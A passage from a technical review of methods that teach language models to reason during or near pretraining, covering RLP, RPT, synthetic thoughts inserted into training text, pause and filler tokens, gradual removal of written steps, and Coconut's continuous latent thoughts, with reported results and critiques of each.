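Instruction fine-tuning accounts for most of the rise on every test in the table. RLPT then adds a smaller gain, which is easier to interpret because the model could already answer in the right form. On the AIME, reinforcement learning with known answers reached 27.6%, RLPT came close to that from the same starting point, and using both gave 29.9%. However, Li and colleagues added selected questions and answers to the training data, so these mathematics results don't come purely from ordinary text. The later conference version, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), reports gains of 4.6% in continued pretraining and 3.4% after post-training for Qwen3-8B.

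RPT started with a model already trained to answer questions, so this problem affects its results less too. With reasoning allowed, the model's score rose after RPT from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects. The largest model trained with RLP, Qwen3-14B, scored 76.6% on MMLU before that training, so it could apparently already handle the format. Its overall average rose from 60.7% to 65.0% after RLP, but there was no control model given ordinary training for comparison.

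When the starting model can already take the test, the usual gain is two to five points, far below the 18.5 points in RLP's most striking comparison. Comparing models after post-training may underestimate the effect a little, because post-training can teach the control model some of the same reasoning.

### The same amount of computation

A model that writes 16 long thoughts for each prediction uses far more computation per document than ordinary training does. To allow for this, Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP on 170 million tokens with ordinary training on 6 billion tokens from the same source. Qwen3-1.7B, which had started at 34.19%, reached 43.36% with RLP and 38.04% with 35 times as much text and the ordinary loss. With equal amounts of text, ordinary training reached 35.01%. (These averages leave out the AIME, so they are higher than those in the earlier table.)

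The comparison counts each token the model generates as equal to one it trains on, which is rough but fair, since the model has to write each thought and then train on it. So computation alone doesn't explain the gain. But the text came from Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of reasoning questions and answers, so the gain could come from better use of the text, from practice at writing out reasoning before an answer, or both.

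RLP gave similar results with other data sources, scoring between 41.4% and 42.1% for academic papers, mathematics textbooks, web data and two other reasoning collections. The web data consisted of question-and-answer pairs taken from web pages rather than ordinary web text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues take the consistency as a sign that RLP works on any text. It would also fit the idea that the model mainly learns a general habit of reasoning before it answers, which it could pick up from almost any text.

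A run with random rewards could help show whether better prediction explains the gains. Random rewards have improved a Qwen model's mathematics before, and most of the RLP experiments used Qwen models. If Qwen3-1.7B also improved with rewards unrelated to the next token, better prediction could not be the reason for that improvement.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran RPT on Qwen3-1.7B. With the same documents and the same number of rewarded tokens, RPT reached 35.68% and RLP 42.86%. An exact-match reward probably suits a small base model badly, because all its guesses at a hard token will often be wrong, while RLP still gives a higher reward to a thought that raises the right token's chance to 4% than to one that raises it to 2%. However, RPT's designers started from a much stronger model, so this comparison doesn't test RPT as they used it.

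It is also uncertain whether RPT helps later training. Dong and colleagues followed RPT with reinforcement learning on 256 mathematics questions and reached 58.3%, against 52.7% without RPT. Their other control, which had continued ordinary training on the same solutions, reached only 13.0%. Its score had already fallen to 10.7% before the reinforcement learning, probably because imitating short, polished solutions stopped it from reasoning at length, so RPT's advantage over this control is weak evidence that RPT helps. In a similar experiment by Tian and colleagues with 4,096 questions, the RPT model finished at 48.5% and the model it was trained from finished at 51.0%. The test sets had 200 and 600 questions, so neither difference is large enough to show whether RPT helps.

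### Very few tokens get a reward

RLP's reward can apply to every token in a text, which the paper presents as an advantage, but the experiments applied it to only one randomly chosen token per document. With 512 documents per step, a 200-step run rewards predictions of 102,400 tokens, about one in every 1,700 that the model processes. The main RPT run covered roughly 256,000 positions, all from 4,428 competition problems.

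RLP and RPT take too much compute to apply to each of the trillions of tokens in a pretraining run. RLP can use up to 32,768 thought tokens to train on one token of text. Tian and colleagues measured an average of 872 tokens per response for RPT, so eight responses come to about 7,000. Despite their names, these methods work as a short stage near the end of pretraining or after it, which is why Tian and colleagues prefer the term mid-training.

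Shorter thoughts would be cheaper, but they failed badly in RLP:

| Longest thought allowed | Average score |
|---|---|
| No RLP | 34.03% |
| 64 tokens | 11.50% |
| 512 tokens | 24.65% |
| 1,024 tokens | 38.89% |
| 2,048 tokens | 42.17% |
| 4,096 tokens | 42.21% |

When thoughts were limited to 64 tokens, the score on GSM8K fell from 54.2% to 2.8%. If short thoughts were merely unhelpful, the score would have stayed the same, so the limit must have interfered with how the model answers questions, perhaps by training it on reasoning that breaks off before reaching a conclusion. Quiet-STaR's thoughts were even shorter and did help, but its main tests never required the model to write out a solution.

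RMT suggests that thoughts can be short if training reduces their length gradually. The budget for each thought starts at 800 tokens and shrinks to 160, and the reward is highest when a thought uses exactly its budget. The trained models averaged under 190 tokens per response, about a fifth of RPT's length, with better accuracy. Their responses became longer again when Tian and colleagues later trained them to solve whole problems.

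It is also unclear how much more training would help. Dong and colleagues fitted RPT's accuracy after an amount of computation $C$ with the curve

$$P(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + P^*,$$

where $P^*$ is the level the accuracy would eventually approach. The fit was close, but it has three adjustable numbers and only six measurements, between 100 and 1,200 training steps on one small dataset. Li and colleagues report a similar curve for RLPT. With RLP, a billion tokens of mixed pretraining text gave a score of 40.90%, slightly lower than 170 million tokens from any of the individual sources. The mixture may have been less useful text, but this is not what one would expect if the method were limited mainly by the amount of data.

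### Is the author's next word a fair test?

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, object that predicting text is only a proxy for reasoning well. A mathematics problem has a definite answer, while a text can usually continue in several acceptable ways, and the training data contain only one of them. They make this argument to explain why their own method uses problems with known answers, but don't test the argument against the three methods.

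An example that Tian and colleagues chose to show RPT's weakness illustrates the objection. The model must predict the next word in a solution to a problem about six students sitting in a row. The text so far says that the probability of nobody having to pass anyone else "is the", and the next word is "probability". The RPT model generated 1,376 tokens considering words such as "number", "reciprocal" and "case", then predicted "same", which would also have been a good way to continue the sentence. Nearly all of the quoted reasoning is about English phrasing, and none of it works out when the students can leave.

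How serious this is depends on the reward. Suppose that after "we can go over some", half of all writers write "examples", 30% "steps" and 20% "methods". Under RPT's rule, a model that always guesses "examples" earns 0.5 on average, while one that guesses each word as often as writers use it earns 0.38. The reward therefore trains the model to always guess the most common word and gives it no reason to represent the alternatives.

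By contrast, a log-probability reward is highest on average for the most accurate forecast. A thought that leads to the correct probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores −1.03 on average, while one that puts 0.9 on "examples" and 0.05 on each of the others scores −1.55. Having several good continuations still makes RLP's reward noisier. RLPT's judge accepts a different wording of the next step, but gives no reward for a different step that is equally sensible.

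None of these rewards distinguishes what is true from what people write. If the cafeteria page had mistakenly given the answer as 8, a thought with the correct sum would make that 8 less likely and earn less reward than a vaguer thought. Correct reasoning will still be rewarded on average where most texts get their sums right, but on subjects where a mistake is common, the reward favours thoughts that predict the mistake. Rewards based on known answers have a similar weakness, since a lucky guess earns full reward, but they don't reward wrong answers.

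### Starting earlier in pretraining

All three methods start with a pretrained model. The earliest starting point is a checkpoint of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model taken after 4 trillion tokens, 20% of the way through pretraining. Training it with RLP on a billion tokens raised its average score from 12.1% to 24.1% and its GSM8K score from 29.6% to 81.4%. Before RLP, the model must already have learned a lot of arithmetic that its test scores didn't reflect.

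*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for rewards based on correct answers. Reinforcement learning worked well before the models had been trained on the amount of text usually considered best for their size. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning alone often matched the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though the models had not been trained on any worked reasoning traces. The content of the pretraining text mattered more than model size, and the text in these experiments contained more mathematics than a typical web collection.

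In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch, using a stronger model to judge different versions of the next 128 tokens: the original text, a rewritten one and, later in training, the new model's own attempts. At first those attempts are too poor to win, so the model learns from the other two. Compared with ordinary pretraining, the share of comparisons in which its writing was judged better rose by 31.1 points, and its safety score improved by 14.4%.

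This stage involves no thoughts. The judge may prefer a continuation that the original author didn't write, which avoids treating one author's words as the only right answer, but the training signal then comes from a model that has already been post-trained. Meta's team uses such a model again in the next stage to write thoughts into the training text and to judge the thoughts that the new model produces.

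## Can the missing reasoning be written into the training text?

RLP and RPT have the model write its thoughts during training, which takes a lot of compute. It takes less compute to write thoughts into the training text beforehand and train on the result with the ordinary next-token loss. Lanchantin and colleagues did this with notes in toy stories, and later researchers have done it with web pages.

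Suppose a blog post contains these two sentences:

> The tank holds 240 litres and the pump delivers 8 litres a minute. We switched it on and went for a half-hour walk.

A language model that has read both might insert a thought between them:

> *240 ÷ 8 = 30, so the tank takes 30 minutes to fill. Nobody has to watch it, so they have half an hour to spare.*

Without the thought, a model in training (the student) can learn little from "half-hour" except that walks often last that long. If the text includes the thought, the student has a correct next token to learn from at every step of the division, and "half-hour" is then easy to predict.

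The writer of this thought had already seen the second sentence, whereas Quiet-STaR's model must write its thought before seeing what follows. As with STaR's rationalization, perhaps nobody would have had this thought without knowing the ending.

### Before, between or after the text

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat written text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They cut mathematical web pages into chunks of about eight sentences and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the background knowledge and reasoning missing from each chunk. They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the chunks and these generated thoughts. A coin flip decided whether each thought went before its chunk, which trained the model to think and then continue the text, or after it, which trained the model to infer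 the thought from the text. The data consisted of 480 million tokens of real text and 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts, repeated about five times to make 8 billion.

Tan and colleagues at Meta insert thoughts between segments of the text. A larger OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, chooses where to insert the thoughts and writes them, and Llama 3 8B trains on up to 10.5 billion tokens of the result. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, Llama reads the beginning of a passage, then writes its own thought and continuation. It receives a reward of 1 if gpt-oss-120b judges that the continuation matches the original well enough, and 0 otherwise.

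*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest method, which is to append one long thought to the end of each document. One example document states only that 890 is the largest whole number $n$ for which $n + 10$ divides $n^3 + 100$ exactly, and the thought works out why in 1,054 tokens. Because the model reads from left to right, the thought can help it predict the 890 that appears again in the thought, but not the 890 in the document. The method is therefore more like adding worked solutions to web pages than thinking before speaking.

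Wang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on text with thoughts added by Qwen3-8B and one on text without them. The thoughts raised the average score over five tests from 26.2% to 43.9%, although the model trained with them was given only a third as many documents. They estimate that the method needs a third of the usual training tokens to reach the same performance. After both models were fine-tuned identically on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the one trained with thoughts scored 35.2% on the 2024 AIME and the other scored 1.0%.

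### Is it only more text?

Thoughts make the training text about three times as long, so the student might benefit simply from having more of it. Ruan and colleagues compared several ways of filling the same 8 billion training tokens:

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of web pages, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
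| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Web pages with thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Adding thoughts to 480 million tokens of real text helped far more than training on nearly 17 times as much real text without them, so the amount of text doesn't explain the gain.

Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama 3.2 3B. They trained one copy further on 40 billion tokens of text with thoughts and another on 40 billion tokens of plain text, then fine-tuned both on the R1 reasoning. Averaged over eight tests, the copy trained with thoughts scored 38.5% and the one trained on plain text scored 27.4%. Fine-tuning alone gave 29.7%, so the extra training on plain text had slightly lowered the average, mostly through worse results in programming.

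Wang and colleagues found that training on more text with thoughts kept improving scores on every task they plotted, for both model sizes. On the AIME, the same model scored 5.8% without this stage, 11.7% after 40 billion tokens and 18.6% after 100 billion. They expect further gains beyond 100 billion.

Meta's experiment also includes a plain-text control. These are averages over five tests of mathematics and science, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics questions:

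| Llama 3 8B | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| Plain text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Text with thoughts, then reinforcement learning | 33.9% | 38.4% |

After post-training, the advantage of training on text with added thoughts over training on plain text grew from 12 points to 18. The extra gain from reinforcement learning during mid-training shrank from 12 points to under 4, much as RLP's lead did.

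The starting score is suspiciously low, though. Llama 3 8B solved 1.2% of GSM8K before any of this training, while Wang and colleagues measured 47.0% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B with five worked examples in the prompt. *Thinking Mid-training*, Meta's web summary of the work, reports a 3.2-fold improvement over post-training alone, but the low starting score means that a good deal of this gain probably comes from learning how to answer test questions. The published prompt for gpt-oss-120b supports this interpretation. It describes the input as a web page followed by questions and answers, and tells the model to add the missing reasoning to the answers. If the plain-text control had no such questions, the comparison also measures the effect of practice at answering them.

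### Reasoning or distillation?

In the experiments so far, an already trained model wrote the thoughts, so the model trained on them may have improved through distillation, that is, by copying the first model's abilities. Wang and colleagues point out that their model, trained on 100 billion tokens, came close to Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on 150 times as much text. But that comparison leaves out the training text of Qwen3-8B, which wrote the thoughts. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that inserted thoughts improve text prediction more than paraphrases do, but it also expresses more concern about distillation with thoughts than with paraphrases.

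Ruan and colleagues' table separates some of these effects because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the paraphrases and the thoughts. Training on its ordinary paraphrases worked no better than training on fresh web pages, so the student gained nothing from the teacher's wording alone. Adding the teacher's reasoning to the paraphrases raised the MATH score by eight points, and keeping the reasoning in separate thoughts raised it by another six.

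To test whether a thought has to accompany the text it explains, Ruan and colleagues also mixed the thoughts with unrelated chunks of text. This version scored 22.4% on MATH and 20.2% on GSM8K. They conclude that the gains come mainly from modelling thoughts and text together. That fits the GSM8K result, where unpairing them removed two thirds of the lead over training on fresh web pages. On MATH, about four fifths of the lead remained, so most of that gain seems to come from training on GPT-4o-mini's reasoning, regardless of the text it accompanies.

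Wang and colleagues got better results when they replaced their 7-billion-parameter thought writer with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, both of which DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The Llama 3.2 3B student improved on six of eight tests, and its average rose from 38.5% to 41.0%. If distillation were the whole explanation, the better teacher should have produced the better student. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's thoughts may be easier for the student to learn from. The result shows that the strongest teacher isn't always the best one, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because the smaller teacher was still better at mathematics than its student, with 83.1% on MATH-500 against 75.5%.

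Wang and colleagues also note that students can outperform the model that wrote their thoughts. Their Qwen2.5 7B student beat its teacher on nine of ten tests. However, a model of the same size and family that had only the R1 fine-tuning beat that teacher on five of them, so the thoughts explain only part of the student's advantage.

Stronger students gain less from training with thoughts. Over those ten tests, it added 11.7 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 3.1 for Qwen2.5 7B, whose pretraining probably contained more reasoning, according to Wang and colleagues. At Meta, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on thoughts lowered its average from 59.0% to 42.9%, below the 47.4% it scored after fine-tuning on plain text. A short stage of reinforcement learning then raised it to 59.5%. (These averages are recalculated from the five test scores and differ from those printed in the paper.) This pattern would be expected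 if the thoughts mainly teach weaker students skills that stronger ones already have.

A student can also learn its teacher's mistakes. In one sample from Wang and colleagues, the document is a news item about a rare pigeon, and the thought includes the claim that pigeons are flightless. The training loss rewards the student for predicting this claim as much as any other text.

### Thoughts the student writes for itself

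A second experiment by Ruan and colleagues is the best evidence that distillation is not the full explanation, because the student takes over writing the thoughts. They call the method BoLT, for bootstrapping latent thoughts. GPT-4o-mini first writes thoughts for 240 million tokens of text, and TinyLlama trains on them. Some of these thoughts are placed after the chunks of text they belong to, so TinyLlama learns to infer thoughts from text. It then writes thoughts for another 1.92 billion tokens, and a fresh copy of the original TinyLlama trains on the result. That copy rewrites the thoughts for the same text, and the cycle repeats.

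Training on one's own thoughts need not improve anything, so BoLT selects among several candidates. For a chunk of text $X$, the model writes $K$ thoughts and gives each thought $Z$ the weight

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\, p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}.$$

Here $p(Z)$ is the probability of the thought before the model sees the chunk, $p(X \mid Z)$ the probability of the chunk after the thought, and $q(Z \mid X)$ the probability that the model writes this thought once it has read the chunk. All three also depend on the earlier text. For the sentence about the walk, three candidates might get these weights (with probabilities far larger than real ones, to keep the numbers readable):

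| Thought | $p(Z)$ | $p(X \mid Z)$ | $q(Z \mid X)$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tank takes 30 minutes to fill | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Pumps are noisy | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| They will go for a half-hour walk | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

BoLT draws one thought at random in proportion to the weights, so it picks the calculation 63% of the time. The last thought makes the sentence easiest to predict, but only because it reveals what the sentence says. Few people would think of it before reading the sentence, so its weight is low.

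The weights also give a lower limit on the log-likelihood of the text:

$$\log p(X) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\right].$$

With one candidate, this is the bound that expectation-maximisation uses for hidden rationales. Adding candidates brings the bound closer to the true value and the selected thoughts closer to a sample from the model's real posterior. Ruan and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight candidates in the first round, and each increase improved both the bound and the MATH score of the model trained on the selected thoughts.

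With four candidates, MATH accuracy rose for three rounds and then levelled off. When each model was fine-tuned on MATH problems before testing, the fourth round helped too. The models also beat a control trained on the same number of tokens of plain text. GPT-4o-mini wrote nothing after the start, so the improvement between rounds can't come from new distillation, although later rounds may have made better use of what the models had already learned from it. In a variant with new text in every round, the latest model's thoughts produced better students than those of an earlier, frozen model, and the gap widened over time.

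GSM8K scores fell over successive rounds of the loop when the models answered from examples in the prompt, though they stayed above those of the plain-text controls. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text weakened the model's general grasp of language, since its predictions of ordinary web text also got worse. The decline disappeared after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Ruan and colleagues have tested the loop only on this one small model and mostly on mathematical text.

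*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) also reduces the teacher's role, by having the model read an expert's solution and fill in the missing steps itself, as if solving the problem unaided. This requires the expert's solution but no stronger model. *CoT-Factory* (2026) extends the idea to recorded actions of AI agents. An open-source teacher reasons and acts from the same points in the record, and a second model learns from these examples to write the reasoning behind a given action.

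### The cost compared with sampling during training

Wang and colleagues use about two thought tokens for each token of real text, and Ruan and colleagues use about 2.3 with GPT-4o-mini. BoLT uses nearly ten per round because it generates four candidates. By comparison, Quiet-STaR generates 24, RPT about 7,000 for each token it rewards, and RLP up to 32,768. Thoughts written in advance can also be used to train any number of models, and separate machines can generate them at different times.

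Generating the thoughts still takes compute. Wang and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on A100 processors to generate enough text for 100 billion training tokens. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took a week on 32 MI300s, or about 5,400 processor-hours. The MI300 is newer and faster than the A100, so generating the thoughts may have taken about as much compute as training on them. In each BoLT round, TinyLlama generates about 18 billion tokens of candidates for 13 billion tokens of training. The plain-text control matched only the training tokens, so BoLT used more than twice as many tokens in total.

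Writing thoughts in advance also leaves unhelpful ones in the data, because nothing checks whether they help the student. Meta's reinforcement learning stage adds such a check. For a model already trained on 7.8 billion tokens with thoughts, training on another 2.7 billion such tokens raised the average score after post-training from 33.5% to 34.8%, while reinforcement learning on 0.9 billion tokens raised it to 37.9%. The 0.9 billion figure excludes the computation used by the 120-billion-parameter judge.

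## Do reasoning tokens have to be meaningful words?

When Ruan and colleagues mixed thoughts with unrelated chunks of text, most of the gain on MATH remained. The content of a reasoning token may therefore matter less than it seems. Writing a token records something that later tokens can use, but it also gives the network another forward pass, which a blank token would provide too. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from "reasoning text", the same tokens as a person would read them in English. It treats the tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and that state need not match the English meaning.

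Researchers have tested this by removing meaning from the tokens and measuring when accuracy falls. The tokens don't have to form grammatical sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that reducing the training chains to numbers and symbols had little effect on accuracy in multiplication and dynamic programming, where a program builds an answer from stored partial results. The apple problem would lose any sentence around "23 − 20 = 3" but keep the equation, including the intermediate result 3.

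### Traces from the wrong maze

A harsher test keeps the format of the reasoning and breaks its connection to the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a search algorithm that always explores the square with the lowest value of

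$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance from the start to square $n$ and $h(n)$ is the distance from there to the goal if there were no walls. Each line of a trace adds a square to the list of candidates or closes one, and gives its coordinates and both distances. After the trace, the model writes its moves.

The researchers then shuffled the traces among the problems, so each maze kept its correct solution, but the trace before it described a search through a different maze.

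| Training mazes → test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors → corridors | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors → caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls → scattered walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Scattered walls → caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, but they mostly did better than the other models. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the meaning a person sees in the traces isn't what makes them useful.

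A swapped trace contains no information about the path, so the model has to work out the path from the maze itself. It may use the trace positions as extra room for computation, or it may have learned something general about mazes from the traces. Comparing these training sets can't distinguish between these explanations. A model trained on correct traces can learn to derive the solution from its own trace, so a mistake in the trace can make the solution wrong. When only some of the traces were swapped, accuracy first fell as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered as that share approached 100%. Reliance on the trace would also explain this pattern, because a model trained on a mixed set can't depend on the trace or safely ignore it.

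Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the scattered-walls model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Mazes are a favourable case for meaningless traces, though, because the answer is a long list of moves and the model can work step by step while writing it. It can't do this when the answer is a single word.

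### A single blank token

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, used intermediate tokens with no content. They added a pause token to the vocabulary, put 10 or 50 copies of it after the question, and ignored the model's predictions until the last pause. Each pause adds a position to every layer, where the network can combine parts of the question in another way, but it doesn't add layers.

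They pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with pauses scattered at random through it (about one for every ten positions). The loss skips the pauses, so the model never has to predict one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k\,:\,x_{k+1} \neq \text{pause}} \log p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_{\le k}).$$

A model trained with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning beat an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, 8 on CommonsenseQA, and one on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered the GSM8K score. Adding them only in pretraining clearly helped on two tasks. So the model had to learn to use the extra positions during pretraining, and even then they helped much more with finding a phrase than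 with arithmetic.

### When dots can replace steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task where blank tokens should help a lot. They chose 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero when only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

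A written solution lists the sum of every pair, and the model then checks whether a third item cancels one of those sums. Because no pair's sum depends on another's, the model could handle all the pairs at the same time, one at each position in a row of dots, without writing out the sums.

A transformer with 34 million parameters learned to do this. On lists of 12 items, the version trained with dots got 100% right. The version trained without them got 66%, close to chance, despite making five times as many passes over the data. The network used the dots to compute its answer. Pfau and colleagues froze all of a trained network except its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them.

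But the model had to see the steps written out in training, where half of its examples contained the pair sums. When it was trained with dots alone, its accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Written solutions in which each step depended on earlier results didn't teach the model to use dots either. Most human reasoning looks like those solutions, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with dots than when they answered immediately.

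This has since changed with larger models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave dots, counting sequences or the alphabet to two large open models that had no special training with filler. The models had to answer questions such as what 93 plus Mozart's age at death is.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
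| A fact plus a given number | 54% → 72% | – |
| The sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| A short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help at all. Qwen 3, with 480 billion parameters, gained a little on the letter task and nothing on addition, so the effect isn't universal.

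The equations have to be solved in order, but this is compatible with dots helping only with parallel work, because the chains are short and a large model has enough layers to get through a few steps in one pass. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with dots as without, but spread over more positions, so dots give the network more width at each layer. They can't help it follow a long chain of cup shuffles, because transformers with any reasonable number of blank tokens stay inside TC⁰.

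### Taking the steps away

A model may need no extra tokens when it answers if the benefit of written steps can be trained into its weights. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an early method, in which one model learns to imitate the hidden states of another that writes out its steps. GPT-2 Small got only 10% of five-digit multiplications right with this method. Deng and colleagues reached 95% with a simpler one, gradually deleting the written steps during training.

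At training step $t$, their program deletes the first $s(t)$ tokens of the working and trains on what remains:

$$-\log p_\theta(y, z_{1+s(t)}, \dots, z_m \mid x), \qquad s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta\, \frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the working, $y$ the answer, $T$ the number of steps in one pass over the data and $\Delta$ the number of tokens removed per pass. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360, written with the digits of each number reversed as 8 4 + 0 6 3. The model first trains on the full working, then on 4 + 0 6 3, then on + 0 6 3, and so on until it has to write the answer directly.

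Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and training was unstable until Deng and colleagues added two safeguards. They cleared the optimiser's running statistics after every deletion, since these came from the old task. They also deleted a few extra tokens about 2% of the time, so that the model had some practice at the next stage before reaching it. On seven-digit multiplication, leaving out either safeguard gave worse results, as did deleting tokens from the end of the working or deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of 8.

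The method has limits, which are consistent with the model's fixed number of layers. GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to do 11-digit multiplication without any written steps, but with some of them removed it was still more than 70% accurate and ran four times as fast. On GSM8K, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 scored 31% after all the steps were removed, compared with 28% when trained without steps from the start and 74% when it wrote them out.

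Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to Quiet-STaR, whose thoughts make it more than ten times slower than ordinary generation. Their Fast Quiet-STaR starts with 16 thought tokens at each position, then trains for another 50 steps with 12 and 50 more with 8. A last stage trains the model to predict text with no thoughts, using the 8-token version as a reference.

| Average over four tests | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
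|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0% | 48.7% |
| Quiet-STaR, 16 thought tokens | 39.2% | 57.5% |
| Quiet-STaR, 8 | 34.5% | 49.3% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, 8 | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, none | 41.0% | 54.4% |

The gradual schedule clearly beats training with 8 tokens from the start. Mistral scored 35.8% when it went straight from 16 tokens to none, about five points less than with the full schedule. Surprisingly, the model in the last row keeps most of the gain while running as fast as the original.

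This experiment also lacked a control trained without thoughts, so it isn't certain that the final model absorbed any reasoning. The published formula for the last stage is also odd, because it sets the reward at each token to the thinking model's loss minus the thought-free model's loss. If those losses are 0.5 and 1.5, the reward is −1, and the update makes the correct token *less* probable even though the thought-free model already predicts it worse than the thinking model does. Either the code differs from the formula or the explanation of the gain is incomplete.

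### Thoughts without words

A model can also pass on its intermediate results without turning them into words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, call their method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". Normally the last layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$. The model uses it to choose a token, and the next input is that token's embedding. Coconut skips the choice and feeds $h_t$ back in directly:

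$$\text{input at } t+1 = \begin{cases} e(x_{t+1}) & \text{when writing text} \\ h_t & \text{when thinking.} \end{cases}$$

In the apple problem, choosing a token reduces everything the network has computed to a "3". The hidden state can keep more, including several candidates at once. Because nothing is sampled, the gradient can also flow back through the thoughts. Other methods have to use reinforcement learning because sampling blocks the gradient.

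The model still needs written steps to learn from. It first trains on full solutions. Stage $k$ then replaces the first $k$ steps with $k \times c$ continuous thoughts, where $c$ is one or two, and computes the loss only on the remaining text. The thoughts therefore only have to help predict the text that follows, not reproduce the deleted steps.

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words. A ProsQA puzzle lists facts such as "every grimpus is a rorpus" and asks which of two categories something belongs to, so random guessing is right about half the time.

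| GPT-2 trained with | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens as the thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, a model that writes its steps has to choose one branch early and often reaches a dead end. Hao and colleagues found signs that continuous thoughts keep several branches open. In one puzzle, the most probable first step had a probability of 0.33, but the most probable second step, at 0.87, followed from a different first step.

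That doesn't explain the score on ProsQA, because the model did almost as well with pause tokens or with no tokens at all. Nearly the whole gain came from removing the written steps gradually. The vectors helped more on GSM8K, where they scored ten points higher than pause tokens under the same schedule, though still nine points lower than written steps.

### Latent reasoning in 2026

Coconut has trouble with larger models. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) compared methods on four sets of arithmetic word problems. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Coconut averaged 50.3%, about the same as written steps (50.5%). With an 8-billion-parameter model, Coconut fell to 41.5%, while written steps rose to 61.7%. The larger model uses separate embeddings for input and output, so a hidden state is unlike its usual inputs. After two latent steps, the vectors for different questions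 had become nearly identical.

Their own method mixes the hidden state with an average of the input embeddings, weighted by how probable the model considers each next token:

$$z = \alpha h + (1 - \alpha) \sum_w p(w)\, e(w).$$

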